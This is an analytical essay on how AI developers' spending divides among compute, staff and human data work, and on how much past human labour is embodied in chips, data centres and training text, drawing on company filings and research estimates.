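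For private companies, outsiders rely on accounts and projections that reach journalists. These can be out of date or leave out costs that published accounts would include.

The third method estimates the compute bill for a single model. Researchers start from the number of arithmetic operations in its training, work out how many hours of chip use that took, and multiply by a rental price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this formula:

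cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed per second × fraction of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A hypothetical model needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, on chips with a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips average a quarter of their top speed, training takes about 3.4 million chip-hours, which cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. Outsiders rarely know either the average speed or the price. Denain and Wu considered speeds of roughly 15 to 35 per cent of the maximum for pre-training and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Within those ranges, training the same model could cost from $3.6 million to $16.9 million.

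A comparison of wages with compute costs also depends on whether the developer rents its chips or owns them. Anthropic has mostly rented, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, was surprised that it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026. A developer that owns its chips spreads their price over several years. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated costs both ways for the same kind of models and got figures about twice as high, on average, with rental prices.

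### Epoch AI's breakdown

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has broken down the spending of three developers. It used the IPO documents of MiniMax and Z.ai, but for Anthropic it had to combine several numbers from a December 2025 article in The Information.

Anthropic was then projecting revenue of $4.5 billion for the year and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The article put the cost of training models at $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI treats as research compute, meaning all compute for developing models. It also reported a gross margin of 40 per cent, so delivering the service cost 60 per cent of revenue, or $2.7 billion, which Epoch AI counts as the compute for running models. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

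| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9,700m | $314m | $312m |
| Research compute | $4,100m (42%) | $142m (45%) | $183m (59%) |
| Compute for running models | $2,700m (28%) | $38m (12%) | $9m (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900m (30%), including other costs | $48m (15%) | $72m (23%) |
| Other | Not separated | $86m (27%) | $48m (15%) |
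| All compute | 70% | 57% | 62% |

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative", and the $2.7 billion is probably the least reliable of them. Some of that money may have gone to people, because delivering a service can involve customer support and payment fees as well as chips. Z.ai's compute figure may be too low, because Denain and Wu note that it covers fees to outside compute suppliers but not the cost of hardware Z.ai owns.

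People's share was larger in an older estimate by Cottier and colleagues, which covered the compute and research staff needed to develop GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of each model's development cost, research staff (including their equity in the company) 29 to 49 per cent, and energy the remaining 2 to 6 per cent.

Those percentages differ greatly from Epoch AI's table partly because they leave out the cost of serving customers, marketing and running an office. A fairer comparison counts only research compute and staff from the table, which puts staff at 25 per cent of the total at MiniMax and 28 per cent at Z.ai. Both shares are just below the bottom of the 2024 range, even though they include employees who do no research. Spending on compute may therefore have grown faster than pay, but the evidence is weak because it comes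 from two Chinese companies whose wages differ from those at OpenAI or Google.

### What the newer accounts add

Anthropic's own figures for 2025 were higher than Epoch AI's. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gives operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. That is 58 per cent of the total, compared with 70 per cent in Epoch AI's figures.

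Compute spending was only 8 per cent higher than Epoch AI had estimated, but everything else came to $5.3 billion instead of the estimated $2.9 billion. Pay in company shares could explain part of the gap, since companies often leave it out when they quote this kind of loss. The estimate was wrong mainly in the category that includes people, so the 70 per cent figure should no longer be used for Anthropic.

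Later figures are similar. We can calculate compute's share of total operating expenses for 2026 because those expenses equal revenue plus the operating loss. The numbers come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and, for the third quarter, from Sacra, which researches private companies.

| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure | All operating expenses | Compute's share |
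|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $7.3bn | $12.7bn | 58% |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9bn | $17.0bn | 53% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9bn | $17.5bn | 56% |

A lot of the other 42 to 47 per cent doesn't go to people. In the third quarter, for example, Anthropic recorded about $2 billion of charges for matching donations to charity, according to Sacra. That was roughly a quarter of its non-compute spending.

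The number of employees gives another check. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. In the first half of the year it spent $8.0 billion on things other than compute. The difference between its operating loss and its adjusted profit shows that about $2.3 billion of this was pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity. If the remaining $5.7 billion were all salaries, the average employee would earn more than $2 million a year on top of any shares. That is hard to believe even in this industry, so billions must have gone to suppliers, advertisers and others outside the company. Data vendors may have received some of that money, but these totals don't show how much.

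OpenAI's accounts are even less useful for working out this share. The company spent $34 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), which cites the Financial Times for the spending figure. About $19 billion went on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales, marketing and other costs, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026) ("OpenAI's spending hit $34 billion last year as it raced towards its listing").

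These headings describe what the money was for, not who received it. A researcher's salary, a month of chip rental and a contract for 10,000 grading rubrics could all count as research and development. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. This is the best clue to the compute share, but the true figure could be higher because OpenAI also rents from other companies, or lower because it has paid Microsoft part of its revenue.

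### Where would annotation contracts appear?

A developer that hires annotators directly might count them as staff. If it buys the same work from a company such as Scale AI or Mercor, the bill would more naturally go under outside services, which fall under "other" in Epoch AI's table. A developer might also treat a dataset as an asset that lasts for several years and spread the cost over that time, as it would with a building. Denain and Wu count the generation of machine-written training examples as research compute, so a developer that replaced its annotators with a model would seem to be spending less on people and more on chips, even though it needed the data for the same purpose.

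We can at least set upper limits on annotation spending. If MiniMax and Z.ai put their annotation contracts under "other" expenses, the contracts cost at most $86 million at MiniMax (27 per cent of its expenses) and $48 million at Z.ai (15 per cent). The real amounts are presumably much smaller, because that category also covers advertising, rent and professional fees. Anthropic's limit for 2025 is the $5.3 billion it spent on everything except compute, which is too high to be useful.

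So the accounts don't show whether data work is a tiny expense or quite a large one. To narrow this down, we have to look at how much the companies selling data work were paid.

### Does human data cost more than compute?

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, compares the estimated 2024 revenues of data-labelling companies with the reported compute costs of leading models released that year. The companies include Scale AI, which took about $870 million, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The models include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Grok 2. Total data-labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the total compute cost.

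This seems to contradict the accounts, in which compute is by far the largest expense. But Zhu and Kang counted only the compute for final training runs, the ones that produced the released models. They say so in two footnotes but write just "compute" in the title, which will mislead readers who see only the title.

A final training run accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on research compute. Before starting one, the developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including only about $500 million on final runs. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu took research compute spending from MiniMax's and Z.ai's IPO documents and estimated the cost of final runs with the chip-hour formula. They matched each company's spending to models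 released a quarter later, because developers pay for research months before a release.

| | Research compute over one year | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5,000m | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141m | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216m | 12.3% |

The share spent on final training runs is least certain for MiniMax, because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the final runs for the whole Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes Hailuo's research compute. Either way, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending at all three companies.

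Suppose a developer spends $100 million on final runs. At Zhu and Kang's ratio, it spends $310 million on human data. If final runs are a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI, research compute costs $1 billion. If the ratio of its spending on running models to its spending on research matches Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic, running models adds about $660 million.

| Human data ($310m) compared with | Cost of that compute | Human data as a percentage of it |
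|---|---|---|
| Final runs | $100m | 310% |
| All research compute | $1,000m | 31% |
| Research compute and running models | $1,660m | 19% |

If final runs take up a tenth of research compute, human data can therefore cost 3.1 times as much as the final run and still less than a third as much as research compute. With MiniMax's share of 22.6 per cent, human data would cost 70 per cent as much as research compute. At the same ratio of 3.1, it would cost more than research compute only if final runs took up more than about 32 per cent of that compute.

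These rough figures combine numbers from different companies, and there may have been no developer with costs like these in 2024. But they show that there is no contradiction.

### Is the final run a fair comparison?

Zhu and Kang chose the final run because they wanted the marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of training one more model when the developer already has the chips and the research. This is a sensible measure because a developer deciding whether to train another similar model doesn't pay again for earlier failed experiments.

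Estimates that compare data vendors' revenues with the compute cost of a handful of final training runs make data look more expensive than it is. Those revenues include whatever developers bought for experiments, evaluations and models they never released, as well as work for customers training other models. We could fix this by comparing all data with all research compute, or the data in a released model with the compute for that model's final run. The published figures allow a rough version of the first comparison but hardly ever the second.

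Developers also hire contractors directly and have their own employees write examples, and vendors' revenues include neither. The 3.1 figure could therefore be too low as a measure of human data, even though the comparison otherwise favours a high figure.

Zhu and Kang tried the second comparison on two models with published training costs. MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of compute and some 140,000 training examples. They had no price for the examples, so they assumed $100 each, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the compute cost. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used only $360 of compute. At the same assumed price, its 600 examples would cost $60,000, or about 167 times the compute cost.

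These estimates depend on the assumed price of $100 an example. Zhu and Kang point out that even at a tenth of that price, the data would still cost more than the compute. Data and compute would cost the same at about $3.60 an example for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. Even $3.60 would buy very little of an expert's time. But developers can also collect existing problems with known answers or have another model write problems, so MiniMax may not have paid an expert for each example. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that their price assumes human labelling, so their $14 million is what the data might have cost to make by hand rather than what MiniMax spent.

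The compute figures are also low because they leave out pre-training. These two cases are good evidence that adding a skill to an existing model can cost more in data than in compute, but we can't infer much from them about the cost of building a frontier model from scratch.

Their estimate of growth is weaker still. They calculated that data-labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs rose by a factor of 1.3. They attribute the 88-fold figure largely to Mercor's rise from $1 million to $100 million in annualised revenue, and they don't expect such growth to continue. The figure can't be right for the whole market, because a total that included Scale AI's $870 million would imply a tiny total the year before. They also thought that growth in compute costs might slow in the coming years, which may be true of final training runs but isn't true of compute as a whole.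 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Seven billion dollars a year

In a newer estimate, willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* says developers already spend roughly $7 billion a year with all outside data vendors, not counting data work inside the companies. The essay calls for an enormous data-collection project and doesn't explain where the figure comes from.

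He is hardly neutral, because a high figure makes the data-labelling industry look important. He argues in the essay that data deserves the same ambition as the trillions going into computing, and that data-labelling companies will remain excellent businesses. He also predicts spending of more than $100 billion a year by 2030, 14 times the present level, but supports this only by arguing that growth of more than tenfold is "quite reasonable".

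Still, $7 billion is plausible as a rough estimate. He mentions a rumour that Mercor's revenue is about $2 billion, and Zhu and Kang cite Bloomberg's report that Scale AI expected $2 billion for 2025. If both figures are roughly right, these two vendors account for more than half of the total, and the many others would need to supply only $3 billion. The later section on the annotation industry covers how much vendors actually earn, and from whom.

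Even if the $7 billion figure is right, it is small next to spending on compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*, and Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months. The $7 billion comes from every developer that uses vendors, yet it is about a tenth of these two companies' combined compute figures. Including compute at Google, Meta and xAI would lower the proportion, while including in-house data work would raise it.

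Leading AI developers probably pay outside data vendors less than a tenth of what they spend on compute. The workers receive less than that, because the vendors take a cut. This is the best available estimate for data work, but it isn't a very good one.

### Why a small share can be misleading

Labour costs depend on pay as well as on the amount of work, so a small share of spending doesn't show that people contribute little to AI. If a developer spends $900 million on compute and needs 10 million hours of data work, for example, the share that goes to data workers depends on their hourly pay.

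| Cost of data work per hour | Data work bill | Share of the combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $20m | 2% |
| $20 | $200m | 18% |
| $50 | $500m | 36% |

The people do the same work in every row. If the developer moves that work from a country where it costs $20 an hour to one where it costs $2, the share falls from 18 to 2 per cent, but the model depends on the work just as much. Critics who think data workers are badly underpaid should therefore expect a low share, and sceptics can't cite one against them without first showing that the pay is fair.

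The table assumes that hours stay fixed, but a developer that can get work for $2 an hour may buy far more of it than it would at $20. If it bought ten times as many hours, its bill wouldn't change. Low pay therefore reduces labour's share of spending only when developers don't buy proportionately more work. That is likely when the amount of work is limited, such as checking each of a fixed set of answers, but less likely when more data keeps helping, as it did with the comparisons for Llama 2's reward model.

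Cost shares do tell economists something. If a developer spends its money well, the last dollar it spends on data work should improve its models about as much as the last dollar it spends on chips. Under some standard assumptions, an input with a 5 per cent share then has a small effect at the margin, so that 1 per cent more of it yields about 0.05 per cent more output. A common textbook formula with this property is:

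output = compute^0.95 × data work^0.05

In this formula, halving the data work reduces output by only 3.4 per cent, but removing it altogether reduces output to zero. The developer therefore can't do without data work, even though it spends 5 per cent of its budget on it whatever the wage. Nobody has shown that real AI development follows this formula, and it doesn't if machine-written data can fully replace human data. But the formula shows why the share of a budget spent on data work can't settle the dependence claim, which is about what would happen if the paid human work were removed entirely rather than slightly reduced.

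If a few large buyers can hold down pay, the last hour of work is worth more to the developer than it costs. The share of spending that goes to people would then understate even the value of a little more work, as well as the effect of losing all of it.

A high share would not prove dependence either. Senior researchers at these companies are expensive partly because rivals compete to hire them, which can double their pay without doubling the work they do. Rising spending on data work calls for the same caution, because as developers switch from image taggers to lawyers and doctors, they could spend more every year while buying fewer hours. If vendors passed on all of $7 billion to workers, it would pay for 350,000 full-time workers for a year at $10 an hour, or 70,000 at $50.

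## How much past work is stored in the chips and the training text?

Developers spend far more on compute than on data work, but a critic can reply that compute is also people's work, done earlier and elsewhere. People designed the chips, ran the factories and poured the concrete under the servers. Company accounts show roughly how much of this spending reaches these workers.

### A dollar spent on a data centre

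Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI spreads the $38 billion over the life of the servers and buildings, then adds a return for investors and the running costs. The total is $8.5 billion a year, and servers make up 60 per cent of it.

Electricity is a smaller part than its reputation suggests. Epoch AI's inputs give:

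1,000,000 kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kilowatt-hour = about $590 million a year

The 0.71 is the share of their capacity that the servers use on average, and the 1.14 adds power for cooling and other overheads.

| Yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre | Amount | Cents in each dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1bn | 60 |
| Network equipment, buildings and power connections | $2.5bn | 29 |
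| Electricity | $0.6bn | 7 |
| Staff, maintenance, taxes, water and land | $0.3bn | 4 |

The people who run the site therefore get less than 4 cents of each dollar. Builders' wages are an unknown part of the 29 cents. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI splits the capital cost into $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including construction workers, land, the building, and mechanical and electrical equipment. That equipment may account for most of the $14 billion, because *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that Bernstein, a broker, puts generators, transformers, cooling and similar systems at close to a third of all capital spending. Builders' wages would then be a small share, unless Bernstein's figure includes the cost of installing the equipment.

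A developer that rents its chips also pays for the cloud company's profit, which the table leaves out, so wages are a smaller part of its bill.

### What chip companies keep

Most of the server money goes to chip companies, which keep much of it as profit. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion and an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026. Of each dollar of revenue, 67 cents was operating profit, 25 cents covered the cost of making the products, and 8 cents paid for research, sales and administration. Epoch AI puts NVIDIA's annual revenue at about $5.1 million per employee.

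That number is so high partly because other companies do the manufacturing. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors and joins them to their memory, a step called packaging. *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call* gives revenue of $122 billion for 2025 and an operating margin of 50.8 per cent. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year* reports that the company has more than 90,000 employees, whose pay and benefits average $136,000 each. That comes to about $12 billion, or 10 per cent of revenue. After operating profit, the remaining 39 per cent goes on machines, materials, power and other factory expenses.

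Memory is harder to trace to past work, and it is now the most expensive component. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 63 per cent of component costs for the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Some of that rise is because chips carry more memory, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) also describes a severe shortage. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this kind of memory, all three have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. When buyers bid up the price of a scarce part, the maker's profit rises even if the part takes no more work to make.

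These figures give a rough breakdown of a dollar spent with NVIDIA, assuming its production costs divide like component costs across the industry. That assumption can't be quite right, because NVIDIA also sells networking equipment and whole racks of servers.

| Part of the dollar | Cents | Direct pay within it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's operating profit | 67 | None |
| NVIDIA's research, sales and administration | 8 | At most 8 cents |
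| Memory | 16 | Unknown |
| Processors and packaging from TSMC | 7 | About 0.7 cents |
| Other components | 2 | Unknown |

Direct pay doesn't include the wages of the people who built TSMC's machines and refined its chemicals. Tracing those purchases back to the mines would add more wages at each supplier. But we can set an upper limit without doing so, because money a company keeps as profit has not paid anyone's wages. Subtracting NVIDIA's profit leaves 33 cents of each dollar its customers pay, and subtracting TSMC's leaves about 30. Subtracting memory makers' profits would lower the limit further. So wages at every stage together make up less than a third of what NVIDIA's customers pay.

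A Marxist could object that wages understate the work in a chip because profit is unpaid labour. Counting hours instead avoids this problem, but the hours are also few. A million dollars of NVIDIA's revenue corresponds to about a fifth of a year's work by one employee. TSMC's share of that million, about $70,000, corresponds to a twentieth of a year. Including memory and suppliers further back would raise the total, perhaps by a lot. A rise in NVIDIA's prices would not, because it adds no hours of work.

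### Two counts of data-centre jobs

Two large job figures seem to suggest the opposite. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists estimate US construction jobs exposed to data centres are 319,000 above trend, compared with 212,000 in June.

"Above trend" means above what employment in this kind of construction would have been if it had grown at the same rate as construction as a whole since 2022. For example, if these trades had a million workers in 2022 and construction then grew by 5 per cent, the trend would be 1,050,000, and actual employment of 1,200,000 would be 150,000 above it. The economists' figure of 319,000 is an estimate of this difference, not a count of people on data-centre sites. It could include electricians who work on other buildings, and it could miss people who were already building data centres in 2022. The data-centre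 construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Even if the estimate is exactly right, the wages are small compared with spending on equipment. If each of the 319,000 workers cost $100,000 a year, the total would be about $32 billion. Goldman puts US investment in AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level, more than twenty times as much.

LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026) reports that data centres created more than 600,000 net new jobs worldwide in a year. Data-centre technicians were 12 per cent of the people hired and data-centre engineers 9 per cent. The count includes jobs "onsite and offsite". The ten roles listed, which also include software engineers and "data specialists", cover only about 41 per cent of hires.

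In *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*, LinkedIn's chief operating officer, Shapero, calls these jobs "AI-enabled". The report itself doesn't limit its count to AI-enabled jobs, and data centres also store email, stream films and run banks' software.

Most of the 600,000 jobs in LinkedIn's figure probably don't involve running AI data centres. Epoch AI's model leaves about $0.3 billion a year for staff and several other costs at a one-gigawatt site. Even if all of that paid staff at $50,000 each, the site would employ 6,000 people, so 600,000 people could staff 100 such sites. Building those would cost $3.8 trillion, while Lichtenberg puts all AI-related capital spending worldwide in 2026 at just over $1 trillion. Lower wages in countries such as India and Brazil would narrow the gap, but LinkedIn's figure is more plausible as a count of jobs across the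 whole data-centre industry.

### What it would cost to write the text again

The case for stored labour is much stronger for text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate its replacement cost, which is what a developer would have to pay people to produce it again from nothing:

cost = tokens ÷ tokens written per hour × hourly wage

They assume that people write 30 words a minute. With three-quarters of a word to a token, that is 2,400 tokens an hour. For the wage they use $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Suppose a dataset has 15 trillion tokens, seven and a half times as many as Llama 2's:

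15 trillion ÷ 2,400 = 6.25 billion hours

6.25 billion × $3.85 = about $24 billion

That is 3.1 million people typing for a full working year. The estimate leaves no time for thinking, because it assumes 30 words a minute, which is an ordinary typing speed. At this rate, a 70,000-word novel would take 39 hours to write and cost $150. Kandpal and Raffel note that their own paper would have taken about two hours, though a footnote says it "took considerably longer".

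They deliberately chose low numbers to avoid being accused of inflating the result. As a check, they priced the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* the same way and got $85,560, but the actual investment in its 15th edition was $32 million, excluding printing. At that actual cost per word, all 15 trillion tokens would cost about $9 trillion. A range from $24 billion to $9 trillion is too wide to be much use as a price, but even the low end represents an enormous amount of work.

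Typing the training text would also take far more work than went into the hardware. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If 30 cents of each dollar reached workers along the supply chain, and they earned $20 an hour on average, that would pay for 150 million hours of work. Typing the text would take about 40 times as long. The text is therefore better support than the chips for the argument that a model is made of past labour.

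### Is text the most expensive part?

Kandpal and Raffel applied their method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which is above the range of 10 to 1,000 given in the paper's abstract.

The training costs come from Cottier and colleagues' method. As with the comparison of data vendors' revenues, the result depends on leaving out most research compute. It also depends on how cheaply a developer trains. If an engineer halves the compute bill, the ratio doubles even though the training text hasn't changed.

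The low estimate looks smaller next to a leading developer's whole compute budget. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would spend $24 billion on compute and infrastructure in about seven months. Some of that spending goes to serving customers, but a developer could also use the same text for several models. Kandpal and Raffel found that for three of the ten companies they examined, the text would have cost more than a year's revenue. That comparison is also out of date, because the biggest developers' revenues have grown so much. The claim in the paper's title could still be true if writers were paid realistic rates, but it may not hold at $3.85 an hour.

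The word "replacement" is also a problem, because Kandpal and Raffel define it as the cost of recreating an equally useful dataset but price an equal quantity of words. A developer that had to pay by the word would buy far fewer than 15 trillion tokens, choosing text carefully rather than paying for forum arguments and product descriptions. It would also repeat the text during training and take whatever it could from the public domain. The paper cites research in which models trained on the same text four times with little loss of quality, and it describes free collections that run to trillions of words. A useful substitute might therefore cost much less than $24 billion, unless the writing had to be as good as an encyclopaedia's.

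### Work that people did for other reasons

Most of the people who wrote the training text were not working for an AI company. A woman who explained on a forum in 2012 how to fix a leaking dishwasher wanted to help someone fix theirs. A newspaper paid its reporter for an article, and readers and advertisers paid the newspaper. This writing took time, but counting all of that time as labour for the model assumes that it produced nothing else of value.

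Text also doesn't wear out with use. If 50 developers train on the same text, adding $24 billion to the cost of each model would count the same hours of writing 50 times. But an hour of chip time spent on one model is no longer available for another.

Kandpal and Raffel discuss a further objection, that a model learns from text much as people do. An engineer might read a blog post about a programming language, speed up her company's software and win a promotion, and nobody would say she owed the blogger a share of her raise. This objection concerns what developers owe and doesn't change the amount of stored labour. It is also weaker for a system that can compete with the writers it learned from, since a single reader seldom does so on any scale. But it does show why the number of hours worked can't determine what developers owe, because a model might learn nothing from a long, tedious post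 and a great deal from a short proof.

Replacement cost also differs from market price, which is what a buyer and a seller agree on, and from marginal value, which is how much worse the model would be without a particular text. For one page among billions, the marginal value is close to zero. A post about dishwasher repair might cost 50 cents to retype, sell for nothing because a thousand others contain the same advice, and make no detectable difference to any model. But if every post about repairs disappeared, the model might become much worse at helping with them.

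Some owners of text license it to AI companies. Kandpal and Raffel list agreements with publishers such as *The Atlantic*, Vox Media and Wiley, and with platforms such as Reddit. They don't give the prices, but any payment can be compared with their estimates of what the text would cost to replace. Their low estimate is $2.14 per thousand words, or about $2.1 million for an archive of a billion words.

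A licensing deal for training text wouldn't show what the writing cost, because a licence buys permission to use work that already exists. The fee depends on whether the developer could manage without the archive, whether it fears a lawsuit, and how many competitors the publisher can also sell to. The money also goes to whoever holds the rights. Reddit, for example, can license posts that its users wrote without pay, and those users get a share only if Reddit decides to give them one.

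### Should people be paid for their data?

Before ChatGPT existed, some economists and technologists proposed paying users directly for their data. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, argue that when companies treat data as a free by-product, people have less reason to supply good data and the gains go to a few firms. They think treating data at least partly as labour would help create a working market for it. They also note that the biggest companies might resist, because these companies were getting data for nothing and a dominant buyer can hold down the price of what it buys. They suggest competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" as a counterweight.

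In a summary for Brookings, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues gave another reason to pay for data. They hoped the payments could provide income, and "a new source of meaning", if robots took over many traditional jobs.

This argument is mostly about data that people have yet to produce, whereas Kandpal and Raffel are concerned with what developers owe for text that already exists. Paying the woman who wrote about dishwashers in 2012 can't improve her post, so the case for paying for past writing has to rest on fairness. The case for paying for new writing can also rest on incentives, because payment might lead someone to write a better explanation of a new model of dishwasher.

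The proposal was to pay the public for everyday posts. Developers now pay professionals instead, hiring them through companies such as Mercor to make data to order. This suggests that they value some data enough to buy it but still expect to get most ordinary writing free.

Each person's payment would also be small. If a billion people had contributed equally to the 15 trillion tokens, the $24 billion would come to $24 each. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties instead, so that writers would share in a model's success and small developers would not need billions of dollars upfront. But royalties would require identifying the writers, and most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them. Kandpal and Raffel also acknowledge the objection that mandatory payment could leave only the richest companies able to train large models.

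### How national accounts value data

The UN Economic and Social Council adopted revised international rules for measuring GDP in the *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). The new rules treat data as something that people produce and companies own, like machinery or software.

The revision began with a definition of data, which the UN Statistics Division's *Recording of data in the National Accounts* describes as information that someone produces by observing things and recording them digitally, and that brings an economic benefit. The division's draft handbook excludes paper records. Statisticians count data as an investment if a company uses it in production for more than a year, and its value falls as it becomes obsolete.

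Data for sale goes into the accounts at its market value. But companies produce most data for their own use, so it has no sale price. According to the IMF, the draft rules value this data by adding up its production costs. Singh (2025) lists these costs, which include planning, getting access to information, and recording, storing, organising and analysing it.

Suppose a developer spends $5 million on staff and computers to collect and filter 15 trillion tokens from free web pages. The statisticians' method values the dataset at roughly $5 million, because they count what the developer spent. Kandpal and Raffel also use the cost of production, but they count what it would cost to pay the writers, which brings the value to $24 billion, or 4,800 times as much.

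The statisticians have a good reason for leaving out the writers' time. GDP already included the reporter's work when the newspaper sold it, so adding it as part of a dataset would count it twice. That reason doesn't apply to the dishwasher post, which never had a price. The accounts leave out its author's time entirely, just as GDP leaves out a meal someone cooks for their own family.

Adding up costs also leaves out the revenue the data helps to produce. The $5 million dataset would have the same initial recorded value whether it helped train a model that brings in billions or one that fails. Annotators' wages count as a cost, so identical labels add less to the recorded value when the developer pays its annotators less.

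## How many people do data work worldwide?

The most repeated answer, between 150 and 430 million, comes from a misreading. In *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, published by the Brookings Institution, Du and Okolo (2025) wrote that the World Bank estimates there are that many "data laborers". The next month, the German group SUPERRR Lab gave the same range for the workers behind AI in EDRi's *Artificial intelligence is not as artificial as you might think* (2025). The researcher Milagros Miceli makes the same mistake in the trailer for *In the Belly of AI*, a documentary that Casilli co-wrote and that Democracy Now! played in August 2026.

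The numbers come from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (September 2023), which estimated that there were 154 to 435 million online gig workers. Online gig work is any task that people find, do and get paid for through an online platform. News reports at the time, including The Star's *Online gig work is growing rapidly, but workers lack job protections* (2023), described the figure correctly. At some point, the estimate began to be cited as the number of data workers.

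Online gig work includes much more than data work. The World Bank's slides on the report sort it into eight categories, with examples such as logo design, legal consulting, bookkeeping, ghostwriting and software development. Image tagging and video annotation fall into only one category, microtasks. Platforms that specialise in microtasks made up about 10 per cent of the platforms and received 10 per cent of the web traffic. About half the traffic went to platforms specialising in other kinds of work, and the rest to platforms that offer all kinds.

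A tenth is not a reliable estimate of the share of gig workers who do data work, since a programmer on a freelancing site might be writing exercises for a language model. The range also leaves out data workers with ordinary jobs, such as annotators on the payroll of an outsourcing company in Nairobi, because they don't find their work on a gig platform.

### Adding up accounts

The Bank's researchers got the lower figure, 154 million, by adding up accounts on gig platforms. They had a list of 545 platforms and found the number of registered workers for about 60 per cent of them, mostly from websites and press releases. For the other 40 per cent, they trained a machine-learning model to predict the number from web traffic. They then corrected for multi-homing, which means that one person has accounts on several platforms:

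people registered = accounts ÷ platforms per person

Workers in the surveys used 1.83 platforms on average, so 154 million people implies about 282 million accounts. Dividing accounts by this average is a sensible but rough way to correct for people with several accounts, because the surveys asked working people which platforms they worked on, while the total includes everyone who ever signed up. If the average for that larger group were 2.5, the estimate would be about 113 million people.

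Many people who sign up never do any work. Platforms don't publish how many of their workers are active, so the researchers estimated it from web traffic:

active share = (monthly visitors × share who stay × 0.755) ÷ (accounts ÷ 1.834 × 1.19)

The factor of 0.755 excludes visitors who are clients, and the factor of 1.19 allows for people who share an account. Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 400,000 visitors a month, of whom 60 per cent click on something. That gives about 181,000 visiting workers out of 649,000 registered, so 28 per cent count as active.

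Across all the platforms, this came to 52 million active workers. The conclusion of the same chapter gives 60 million, and a footnote gives 58 to 91 million, with no explanation of the difference.

None of these figures measures how many people were paid. Someone who looks for work on a site every week but never gets any can count as active. For some platforms the formula gave more active workers than registered ones, so the researchers capped the active share at 100 per cent. More than a third of the platforms had an active share above 80 per cent, which is hard to believe of sites that anyone can join.

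The researchers call 154 million a lower bound, mainly because their traffic data missed most of China. This is reasonable for registrations worldwide, but it isn't a lower bound on the number of people who do gig work, because most registered people may not be doing any.

### Asking people who mistyped a web address

The upper figure comes from the Bank's survey of people who mistyped a web address or followed a dead link and landed on a questionnaire instead of an error page. Between June and August 2022, 7,015 people in 17 low- and middle-income countries completed it, and 956 of them were online gig workers.

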